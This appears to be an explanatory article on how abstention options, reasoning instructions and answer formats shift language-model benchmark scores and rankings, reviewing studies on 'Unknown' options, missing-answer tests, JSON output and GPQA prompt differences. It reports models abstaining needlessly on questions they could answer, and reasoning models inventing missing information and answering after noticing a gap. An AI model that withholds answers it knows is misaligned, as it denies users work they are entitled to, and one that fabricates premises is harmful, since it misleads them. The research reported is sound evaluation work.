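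Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and abstention never exceeded 7.4%.

The option to abstain also removed many wrong answers. On the true-or-false questions, the share of wrong answers fell from about 21% to 6%, which raised accuracy on attempted questions from 79% to 91%. Even under a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as AA-Omniscience does, the models would have scored about five points lower with the option than without it.

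How many of these abstentions replaced an answer the model really knew? If the option left the other answers unchanged, about 57% of the answers it replaced had been right (19.8/34.5). A coin toss would get 50% right on these questions. Ling and colleagues measured this share another way, by asking the same questions again without "Unknown", and the models then got about 66% right. To allow for guessing, they assume that a model knows a share *α* of the answers and guesses the rest:

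share right = *α* + (1 − *α*)/2, so *α* = 2 × share right − 1

This gives 32% for the rerun, but only about 15% for the 57% figure. Ling and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, but besides removing the option, the rerun continued the same conversation, told the model to pay more attention and stated that the question could be reasoned out. A second attempt with that encouragement could produce right answers the model would not otherwise have found.

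### What triggers the "Unknown" answers?

Ling and colleagues tried several changes to find the cause:

- Replacing the words with letters (A for true, B for false, C for unknown) changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points.
- "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked about as well as "Unknown".
- The unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" kept most of the effect and changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".
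- Moving the option to another position changed the rate by at most 4.1 points, and raising the temperature from 0 to 2 changed it by at most 7.4.
- Questions that needed more steps led to more abstention, but the rate could exceed 20% even on FLD questions with one to three steps.

They conclude from these results that the extra option itself triggers abstention, whatever word it contains. But adding the option to the FLD prompt also changed the task's wording, from asking whether a statement was true or false given the facts to asking whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". The tests with "Triangular" and "Cerulean" kept the new wording, so a model could easily infer what the third word stood for. On multiple-choice questions, only the fifth option was new and the instruction stayed the same. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two question types.

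"Unknown" also has a specific meaning in these logic tasks, where it is the right answer if the facts neither prove nor disprove the statement. A model that chooses it may therefore be drawing a mistaken conclusion about the facts rather than expressing uncertainty. The models' explanations fit this reading. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question could not be answered from the information given. The models also chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the questions for which it was correct, so the option allowed many warranted abstentions.

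Ling and colleagues attribute the needless abstentions to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They argue that this training rewards a model for abstaining whether a question is impossible to answer or merely hard, so the model learns that "Unknown" is usually acceptable when it is among the options. Instruction-tuned versions of the two smallest Gemma 4 models abstained more than the untuned versions, but the difference nearly disappeared in the two largest.

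They also argue that the model still has the right answer and that its last layers override it, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Olmo 3 7B, the probability of "Unknown" rose sharply in the last eight of 33 layers when the prompt listed that answer, and it rose most in the instruction-tuned version. Some increase is expected because the comparison prompt never mentioned the word. A separate classifier labeled 40.6% of the written reasoning behind the abstentions as pointing to the right answer and 37.4% as pointing to the opposite one. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this is no better than an even split.

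In one example from Ling and colleagues, the premises imply that Jack is human and so not a phone, which makes the statement that Jack is an iPhone false. When "Uncertain" was an option, GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing required Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". They treat this as a case where the model argued correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted its argument. But the model had shown only that the statement did not follow from the premises, not that it was false, so "Uncertain" matched its argument.

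In a second example, the same model combined five facts into a proof when it had to answer true or false. When it could also answer "Unknown", it did so after finding no single fact that stated a step it needed. Part of the option's effect may therefore come from letting a model stop searching too early.

The models in this study ran on a partner company's own servers, and Ling and colleagues report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones. So the exact rates may not apply to the services most people use.

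### When the right option is missing

Researchers can test whether a model abstains when it should by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) tested eight recent models on Arctic science questions, first with the correct option present and then with a wrong option in its place. With the correct option present, needless abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions and the Claude models on 36% to 49%. Replacing the correct option raised every model's abstention rate, but the increase was statistically significant for only two. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model notices when the correct answer is missing.

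*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, from the same month, compares instructions for abstaining. It uses ten-option math questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers dropped 119 questions with a faulty answer key or a second defensible answer, which left 1,118. They then removed the correct option from each question and let the model either choose one of the remaining nine or reply "ABSTAIN".

Every prompt stated the scoring rule: four points for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. One of three instructions followed:

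- **Maximize the score:** abstaining is allowed, and the model should aim for the highest expected score.
- **If unsure:** the model should abstain if it is unsure.
- **If no option is right:** the model should abstain if none of the choices is correct.

The table shows how often each model chose an invalid option, in percent. It covers only questions the model solved in all three runs when the correct option was present, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of these errors.

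| Model | Maximize the score | If unsure | If no option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

Instructions that named the actual problem helped all six models, while telling a model to abstain if unsure helped three and made the other three slightly or clearly worse. A model that has just solved a problem may not be unsure, so the second instruction may not apply.

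Two replies from GPT-5-mini show how the errors arise. In one, it correctly calculated the sum of a series as about 1.582, did not find that value among the options, and chose 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it found that the answer was 3, wrote that 3 was not among the choices, and picked 6, the answer to a related problem.

The size of the stated penalty mattered little. With penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. No model's rate varied by more than 1.5 percentage points. But this was a mild test, because a model that was 50% sure of an option should have answered under all three penalties. With four points for a right answer and a penalty of *k*, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(4 + *k*), which is 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties.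 All three conditions also included the instruction to abstain if no option was right.

The study can't show whether its best instruction causes needless abstention, because the prompt offered "ABSTAIN" only when the correct option was missing. When the correct option was present, the prompt required the model to choose an answer.

Its abstention rates also leave out unparsed and unfinished replies. For most models this makes little difference, but only 76.9% of Qwen3-8B's replies were usable. The model abstained in 89.0% of those, or about 68% of all its replies.

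### Does reasoning lead to more or less abstention?

The same study compared a prompt that asked for reasoning with one that forbade any explanation. Both prompts told the model to abstain if no option was right. The table gives results in percent for all 1,118 questions.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Warranted abstention, reasoning | Warranted abstention, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
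| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 97.3 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 93.5 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 55.4 | 83.8 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 47.7 | 69.0 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 28.0 | 47.8 | 36.4 |

Reasoning raised warranted abstention most in the three models whose accuracy depended on reasoning. This makes sense for math, because a model usually has to work out the answer before it can detect that the answer is missing. The GPT-5 models probably changed so little because they still had built-in thinking, at low effort, under the direct prompt.

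*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. The researchers collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. For some of the math questions, they removed the information needed to solve them, leaving only the final question. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained (the warranted abstention rate). To detect needless abstention, they also report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. Precision was generally high.

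Two models trained to reason had abstention recall 24% lower on average than the instruction-tuned models they were made from. Recall fell even on math and science questions. The reasoning models often made up the information a problem was missing and then solved it. They expressed more uncertainty in their written reasoning than in their final answers.

Larger thinking budgets did not improve abstention either. Kirichenko and colleagues capped the thinking of one of these models, s1.1, at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy on answerable questions improved, but the rate at which the model abstained when it should have stayed flat on one math dataset and fell on another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention recall with little loss of precision.

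Neither study isolates the effect of a reasoning instruction. AbstentionBench compares differently trained models and different thinking budgets. In the multiple-choice study, the direct prompt also had half the token limit (4,096 instead of 8,192), and some models kept their built-in thinking. The tasks also differ, because the multiple-choice prompt includes "ABSTAIN" as a valid reply, with instructions for when to use it. The two findings are compatible, since working through a problem can reveal that the right option is missing, while training that rewards only correct solutions can teach a model to give an answer even when it should abstain.

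In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a study of questions about images, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) come closer to separating the effects of the instructions. They tested each model with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with and without a strongly worded clause about abstaining that described the consequences of wrong answers. They made some questions unanswerable, for example by hiding part of the image. The table shows warranted abstention in percent on one of their two question sets.

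| Model | Neither | Reasoning only | Abstention clause only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 37.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 4.0 | 2.8 | 18.2 | 17.4 |

The abstention clause raised the abstention rate by 14 to 46 points, while the request for reasoning changed it by at most 6. The basic prompt already allowed a brief explanation, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning. When the prompt didn't request reasoning, adding the clause also lowered GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions from 68.3% to 61.8%, while Claude's fell by only one point.

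Newer reasoning models still often identify missing information and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on questions with a missing premise and rewarded it for abstaining. Training raised its warranted abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%. But its written thinking identified the gap in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered at least 14% of the questions after identifying the problem.

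## How often does a model give the same answer when only the format changes?

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly under each of two prompt variants could give the same answer to all 100 questions or to as few as 20. In the second case, it gets 40 questions right only under the first variant and another 40 only under the second. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by measuring answer agreement, but they also need to rerun the same prompt to see how much of the disagreement is noise.

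### One-word answers from 44 models

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) used 31 prompts with no wrong answer, so correctness didn't affect the comparison. Thirty were like "Name a tree", and the other was "Pick a word". The plain prompts ended with "Reply with one word only." The JSON prompts replaced that sentence with a request for JSON with a single field named "word". Each model answered every prompt four times in each format, and no software enforced the JSON format.

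Any tree is a valid answer, so a switch from oak to maple is only a change of choice. JSON can't lower a score by interfering with reasoning when every answer is valid, so the study can't show whether JSON makes answers to benchmark questions worse.

Parikh measured how unusual each answer was by its *surprisal*, which compares it with the other models' answers to the same prompt in the same format:

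surprisal = −log₂[(matching answers + 1) / (all answers from other models + number of distinct answers)]

Suppose the other 43 models give 172 answers to "Name a tree", six of them distinct. "Oak" appears 160 times and "maple" five times. "Oak" then has a surprisal of 0.14 bits, "maple" 4.9 bits, and a tree that no other model named 7.5 bits. Each additional bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models' answers.

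Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON, so a typical answer was about 16% more common among the other models' answers. The change was much larger for "Pick a word", where the share of "serendipity" replies rose from 41% to 64% and the number of distinct words fell from 52 to 36.

Surprisal compares a model's answers with those of other models, so it does not measure how often a model gives the same answer in different formats. A model that keeps all its answers can have higher surprisal in JSON because the other models have moved toward the common choices. This probably happened to Llama 4 Maverick, whose surprisal rose by 0.56 bits, the most of any model, although its answers changed less than most models' did.

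### Why only six models moved individually

Surprisal fell for 31 models and rose for 13, but only six of the changes were statistically significant on their own, all of them drops. The largest drop was 1.31 bits, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Surprisal fell by about 0.9 bits each for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo, and the drops for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 0.65 down to 0.31 bits.

The results for the other 38 models do not rule out an effect of JSON. Each model gave at most 124 answers per format, so its score is noisy, and testing 44 models at once requires a stricter threshold. Hermes 4's score fell by 0.91 bits but missed the threshold because its answers varied so much between samples. Other models had little room to fall. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, already gave mostly common answers, and its score dropped by only 0.05 bits. Averaging over all 44 models cancels much of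 the noise, so the overall drop is clear (*p* = 0.0002).

### Did the answers themselves change?

For the models as a group, the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. It changed from ant to butterfly for insects, from chess to Monopoly for board games and from salsa to tango for dances. But *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports that when 41 of the same models answered the plain prompts again two to three months later, the most common answer changed in two of the 31 categories, even though the format had not changed. One of those changes was also from ant to butterfly, so JSON may not have caused that change in the first study.

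In a more sensitive test, Parikh identified 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the group's most common one, then asked each of those questions 20 more times in each format. JSON significantly changed the mix of answers in 76 cases (53%), and in 29% of cases the model reverted to the group's most common answer. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered mango in all 20 plain-text replies and apple in all 20 JSON replies. Claude Fable 5 still answered mango in 19 of 20 JSON replies, but when asked for a color, it always answered "cerulean" in JSON and never in plain text.

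Each format had 20 replies, collected in the same run, so chance can't explain most of these changes. But the 144 cases are about a tenth of all pairs of model and question, and Parikh chose them because the answers were unusual, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often JSON changes answers in general.

Parikh also tested XML, YAML, CSV (a plain-text table format) and a request to put the answer in square brackets. The surprisal figures in the table cover only models that followed the format at least 90% of the time.

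| Requested format | Change in average surprisal (bits) | "Serendipity" as a share of replies to "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The changes were significant for JSON, XML and brackets but not for YAML and CSV. Parikh suspects that training models to use software tools, which often involves JSON and XML, explains much of the pattern. This is plausible, but the study used only one wording per format, so the wording itself could also have contributed. Enforcing the JSON schema added little to the effect of requesting JSON. Among the 36 models whose providers supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 with requested JSON and 1.53 with enforced JSON.

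Asking for a one-word answer can change the answer itself. In *The One-Word Census*, which by October covered 105 models, "Picasso" made up 59% of the one-word answers when Parikh asked for a painter. Without the length limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. A full name doesn't fit in one word, so the models had to shorten it or name someone else. For trees, "oak" led with about 95% with or without the limit.

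### Three prompts for the same hospital records

Agreement matters differently when a program turns documents into data, because someone will use the recorded values. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) tested this on hospital discharge summaries. The models had to choose a main reason for admission from 47 tags and fill in 17 fields, such as whether the patient was in shock, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". "No" meant the note explicitly ruled something out, and "not documented" meant the note did not mention it.

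Three prompts asked for the same structured output. One described the task in prose, one told the model to quote the relevant passages before filling in the fields, and one asked a separate question for each field. Comparing them therefore tests the effect of how the instructions are written, not of using JSON instead of ordinary text. The request for quotations also lets the model do some intermediate work before answering, as a reasoning instruction does.

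For the 17 fields, Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two prompts each produce "not documented" on 90% of notes and "yes" on the rest, they would agree on 82% of notes by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. So two prompts with a kappa in the high 0.60s can still agree on most notes.

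The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.68 for the larger GPT-5.4. The larger model was more consistent on some fields and less consistent on others. In the smaller model's results for 6,500 notes, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" after the models had answered, the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger one. Merging two categories always removes some disagreement, and a new prompt with only two options might give different results. Still, the models evidently did not distinguish consistently between "no" and "not documented", as the schema required.

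For the main admission tag, Murin simply counted how often two runs chose the same one.

| What changed | Notes with the same main tag |
|---|---|
| Prompt, with GPT-5.4 | 88.1–88.7% |
| Prompt, with GPT-5.4 nano | 67.8–74.1% |
| Model size, with the same prompt | 52.2–54.3% |

A new prompt changed the larger model's tag on about 12% of notes and the smaller model's on 26% to 32%. The smaller model's prompt comparison used a larger set of notes, but this is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Switching from the larger model to the smaller one changed the tag on nearly half of notes. Murin concludes that changing the model matters several times as much as changing the prompt, but this holds only for the larger model. For the smaller model, changing the model mattered less than twice as much as changing the prompt.

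The comparison also depends on which prompts and models a researcher picks. These three prompts probably gave more similar results than three independently written ones would, because Murin used an automatic procedure before the main tests to rewrite the question-by-question prompt where its results differed from those of the other two. This cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise. Murin rules out random sampling as a cause because both models ran at temperature zero, but Atil and colleagues found that commercial models can still give different answers to the same prompt at that setting. Murin did not rerun the same prompt to check for this. The study also had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt or model was more accurate.

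### Repeated tries and reworded questions

The best current models get easy questions right on most tries, but they get fewer right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

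Repetition alone explains part of this drop, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all four right only 89% of the time. The rest may come from differences between the versions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions form 136 families of four, whose versions differ in wording, objects or layout. Changing the objects in a picture can change the right answer, so the 85.8% doesn't measure how often a model's answers agree between two formats.

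The choice of questions also affects the result. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so their questions are more likely to expose inconsistency than easy questions in general. Most of the errors also had little to do with answer format, since 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception.

### Changing how the problem is presented

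An output instruction, such as "Reply in JSON", changes what the model has to write. Putting the train question's departure and arrival times in a timetable row changes what the model has to read, so it is a new presentation of the problem, even though the journey still takes 95 minutes.

Presentation can matter a great deal for small models. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) introduced StateBench, which tests whether a model can keep track of values through a long series of updates. They wrote each problem in six formats. The examples below show the same update in three of them.

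| Presentation | One update |
|---|---|
| Code | `TMP <- b` |
| Spreadsheet | Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell. |
| People in rooms | Taylor moves to Bob's current location. |

Another format follows RULER, an existing long-text benchmark, and scatters statements about "magic numbers" through unrelated prose. On the easiest problems, where each variable keeps its starting value, small models scored close to 100% with the RULER-style text but close to 20% with the spreadsheet text, the score expected from guessing among five possible answers. Models with 7 billion parameters also did better on long problems in the RULER style.

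These were research models trained to continue text, the smallest with only 275 million parameters. They may have recognized one style of text from training and not the other. If so, the low scores would reflect trouble reading the problem more than an inability to track values. The paper's main results for these models use each model's best score across the six presentations, so they don't show how much the presentation affected scores.

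The gap may not exist in frontier models. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna separately, and these models had to write out the final values instead of choosing among five options. They did well on the two easier levels but fell to near-chance accuracy on the two harder ones when the problems were 10,000 to 64,000 tokens long. The paper does not compare presentations for these four models, so their results show the effect of longer and harder problems but not whether putting the same problem in a spreadsheet changes accuracy.

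## When can reported benchmark scores be compared?

A format instruction distorts a comparison between models when it changes one model's score more than another's. If it lowers every model's score by the same number of points, the gaps between the models stay the same.

### How a format can reverse a lead

Suppose two models answer the same questions twice, once with an answer tag and once in plain text.

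| | With a tag | Plain text | Format cost of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72% | 68% | −4 points |
| Model Y | 70% | 71% | 1 point |
| X's lead | 2 points | −3 points | |

X leads by 2 points with tags and trails by 3 in plain text, so the format shifts the gap by 5 points. This shift is the difference between the two models' format effects, 1 − (−4). The average effect is only −1.5 points, so a study that averaged over the models could report that tags hardly matter and miss that they change which model leads.

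An evaluator needs all four scores to measure the shift, and more questions than it takes to measure how much the format lowers one model's score. If each model gets 15% of the questions right in only one of the two formats, and these changes are independent between the models, the standard error of the shift is about √(0.30 / *N*). With 200 questions that is 3.9 points, so a 5-point shift could easily be chance. A shift of this size would need about 460 questions to be statistically significant.

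### Reversals in older models

The best-known evidence comes from older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. They kept the wording and worked examples the same and changed only formatting details such as capital letters, spacing, the separator after a label and the style of option numbers.

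With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. If all ten formats were equally good, chance alone would produce an average gap of at most about 5 points with 1,000 questions per task. The largest gap in the study was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B.

The effects of format correlated only weakly between models, so a format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Two researchers using different formats could therefore have published contradictory, statistically significant findings.

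The 76-point difference is a poor guide to how an answer tag affects a current model's score, because the formats changed the layout of the task rather than the required form of the reply. The main results also come from comparing the probabilities a model gave to the options. Hua and colleagues found this method much more sensitive to the prompt than lenient judging of written replies.

### Ranking changes in Brittlebench

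Romanou and colleagues tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with altered prompts. Some changes, such as typos and extra spaces, were made to the question's text, while others put spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. The researchers also tried adding a persona or an emotional phrase, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the question.

The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

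| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

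Typos lowered all eight models' scores by similar amounts, so they changed the gaps between models less than padding did. Padding lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 11 points more than Qwen3 32B's, and paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 points more than Claude's. These differences are approximate, because the worst change in a group may differ between models. The paper's headline loss of about 21% seems to be the padding result for Llama 3.1 8B, the most sensitive of the eight.

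A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two neighboring models swapped places, so the rank correlations are more informative. With six models, one swap between neighbors gives a correlation of 0.94, and two separate swaps give 0.89. Without worked examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, about the same as two swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

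The ranking analysis leaves out GPT-5 and Claude. The study also ran each model only once per prompt, so it can't show how often the ranking would change between identical runs.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a "brittleness" score, the share of the variance in correctness that comes from differences between versions of the same question. The calculation is much like Wang's, but uses versions of each question instead of reruns. Brittleness was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The score is easy to misread because it depends heavily on how many questions a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 10 of 100 questions correctly under exactly half of the prompts. If one always gets the other 90 right, its brittleness is 53%. If the other always gets 50 right and 40 wrong, its brittleness is only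 10%, even though its answers are just as unstable. This also helps explain why a benchmark that most models score high on can look brittle.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only slightly reduced its average loss under three kinds of typing error, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

### Can evaluators reduce the spread?

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making models less sensitive to format, using 52 tasks with ten formats each. It tested eight open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, then GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. In the table, "spread" means the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst formats.

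| Method | How it works | Effect on spread | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects for a general preference for one option | Lower for 6 of 8 models | Almost no extra computation |
| Averaging over formats | Averages each option's probability over several formats | Lower for 4 of 8 models | One run per format, and lower accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model on the same examples in several formats | Lower for 1 of 8 models, higher for 1 | Training data and computation |
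| Majority vote | Takes the most common answer over several formats | Lower in 19 of 20 tests of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 | One run per format |

Batch calibration gave the best results among the open models and also raised accuracy for all eight. For each option *y*, it calculates

adjusted score = log p(*y* | *x*) − average of log p(*y*) over a batch of questions

and picks the option with the highest adjusted score. If a format makes a model favor option A on every question, A's average rises and the subtraction removes the preference. The method fails when one answer really is much more common than the others. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one class account for 90% of the examples, calibration suffered more than any other method they tested. It also needs the model's probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide.

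Majority voting, which needs only the models' answers, reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 points to 1.8 and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, with almost no change in accuracy. Without voting, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had spreads of 16.1 and 19.0 points on the same ten tasks. The larger models were much more stable, although their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

Scoring a model by a vote over several answers changes what the benchmark measures, since most users ask a question once and in one format. This scoring is appropriate for evaluating a product that will also use a vote. When models are compared, it is fair only if every model gets the same number of attempts.

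Seleznyov and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points across formats when the model wrote out its answers, but 1.5 points when it was scored by comparing the options' probabilities. This seems to contradict Hua and colleagues, who found written answers more stable. The likely reason is that Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match the target exactly after minor cleanup, while Hua and colleagues had a second model judge them.

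### Five published prompts for GPQA Diamond

Evaluators all use the same 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the prompts that four public programs use to run the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis publishes its own prompt.

| Program or evaluator | Asks for reasoning | Required answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
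| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | No form specified | None | 0 |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Yes | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | No | The option's letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq, openbench | No | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |
| Artificial Analysis | No | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | Not stated | 0, or 0.6 for reasoning models |

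OpenAI's two programs differ in every column. Even within simple-evals, the system message varies by model. Most of OpenAI's older models get one sentence, two Claude models get a long prompt, and reasoning models get none. Anyone running the program can also change these default settings. Saying that a score comes from simple-evals therefore doesn't fully specify the prompt or the temperature.

The parsers are harder to compare than the prompts. Artificial Analysis publishes its search patterns, including eight fallbacks for replies that lack the required last line. Epoch AI says that programs that run GPQA Diamond typically use such patterns, but that evaluators can adjust them to catch unusual replies.

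These differences had little effect on at least one reasoning model. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with several prompts and temperatures and got scores from 74% to 80%. That range corresponds to about 12 questions, and scores varied about as much across repeated runs of a single setup.

Developers' own scores also agreed well with independent ones in a comparison by Epoch AI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer reported 86.4% and Epoch measured 84.8%. The corresponding scores were 71.1% and 70.7% for Qwen 3, and 48.6% and 51.3% for Mistral Large. None of these gaps is larger than one standard error. The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer, so it doesn't establish that self-reported scores are reliable in general.

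The company hosting a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts cut replies off below the limit they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens on this benchmark, and some hosts don't allow that many. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

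Evaluators also handle failed requests differently. In this test, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then counted the question as wrong, which it does not normally do for its published scores. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times and reviews the remaining failures by hand.

Epoch AI, which runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes its task definitions, notes that other evaluators often don't report the prompt or the temperature. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out why two scores disagree.

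The more complicated a benchmark's setup, the more ways two evaluations can differ. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. For GDP.pdf, which tests how well models answer questions about long documents, Artificial Analysis and the benchmark's creator, Surge AI, run the same tasks but supply the documents differently and use different judges. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

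### Comparing guess rates of 59% and 4%

In fall 2026, Artificial Analysis published very different "hallucination rates" for leading models on AA-Omniscience. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Jackson and colleagues define the rate as

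hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

with *i* incorrect, *p* partially correct and *a* abstained replies, as before. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 59% of its answers were wrong.

The invented example below shows how much the rate leaves out. Two models with these same rates answer 1,000 questions.

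| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong | 236 | 24 |
| Abstained | 164 | 576 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| Attempted accuracy | 71.8% | 94.3% |
| Correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | 36.4 | 37.6 |

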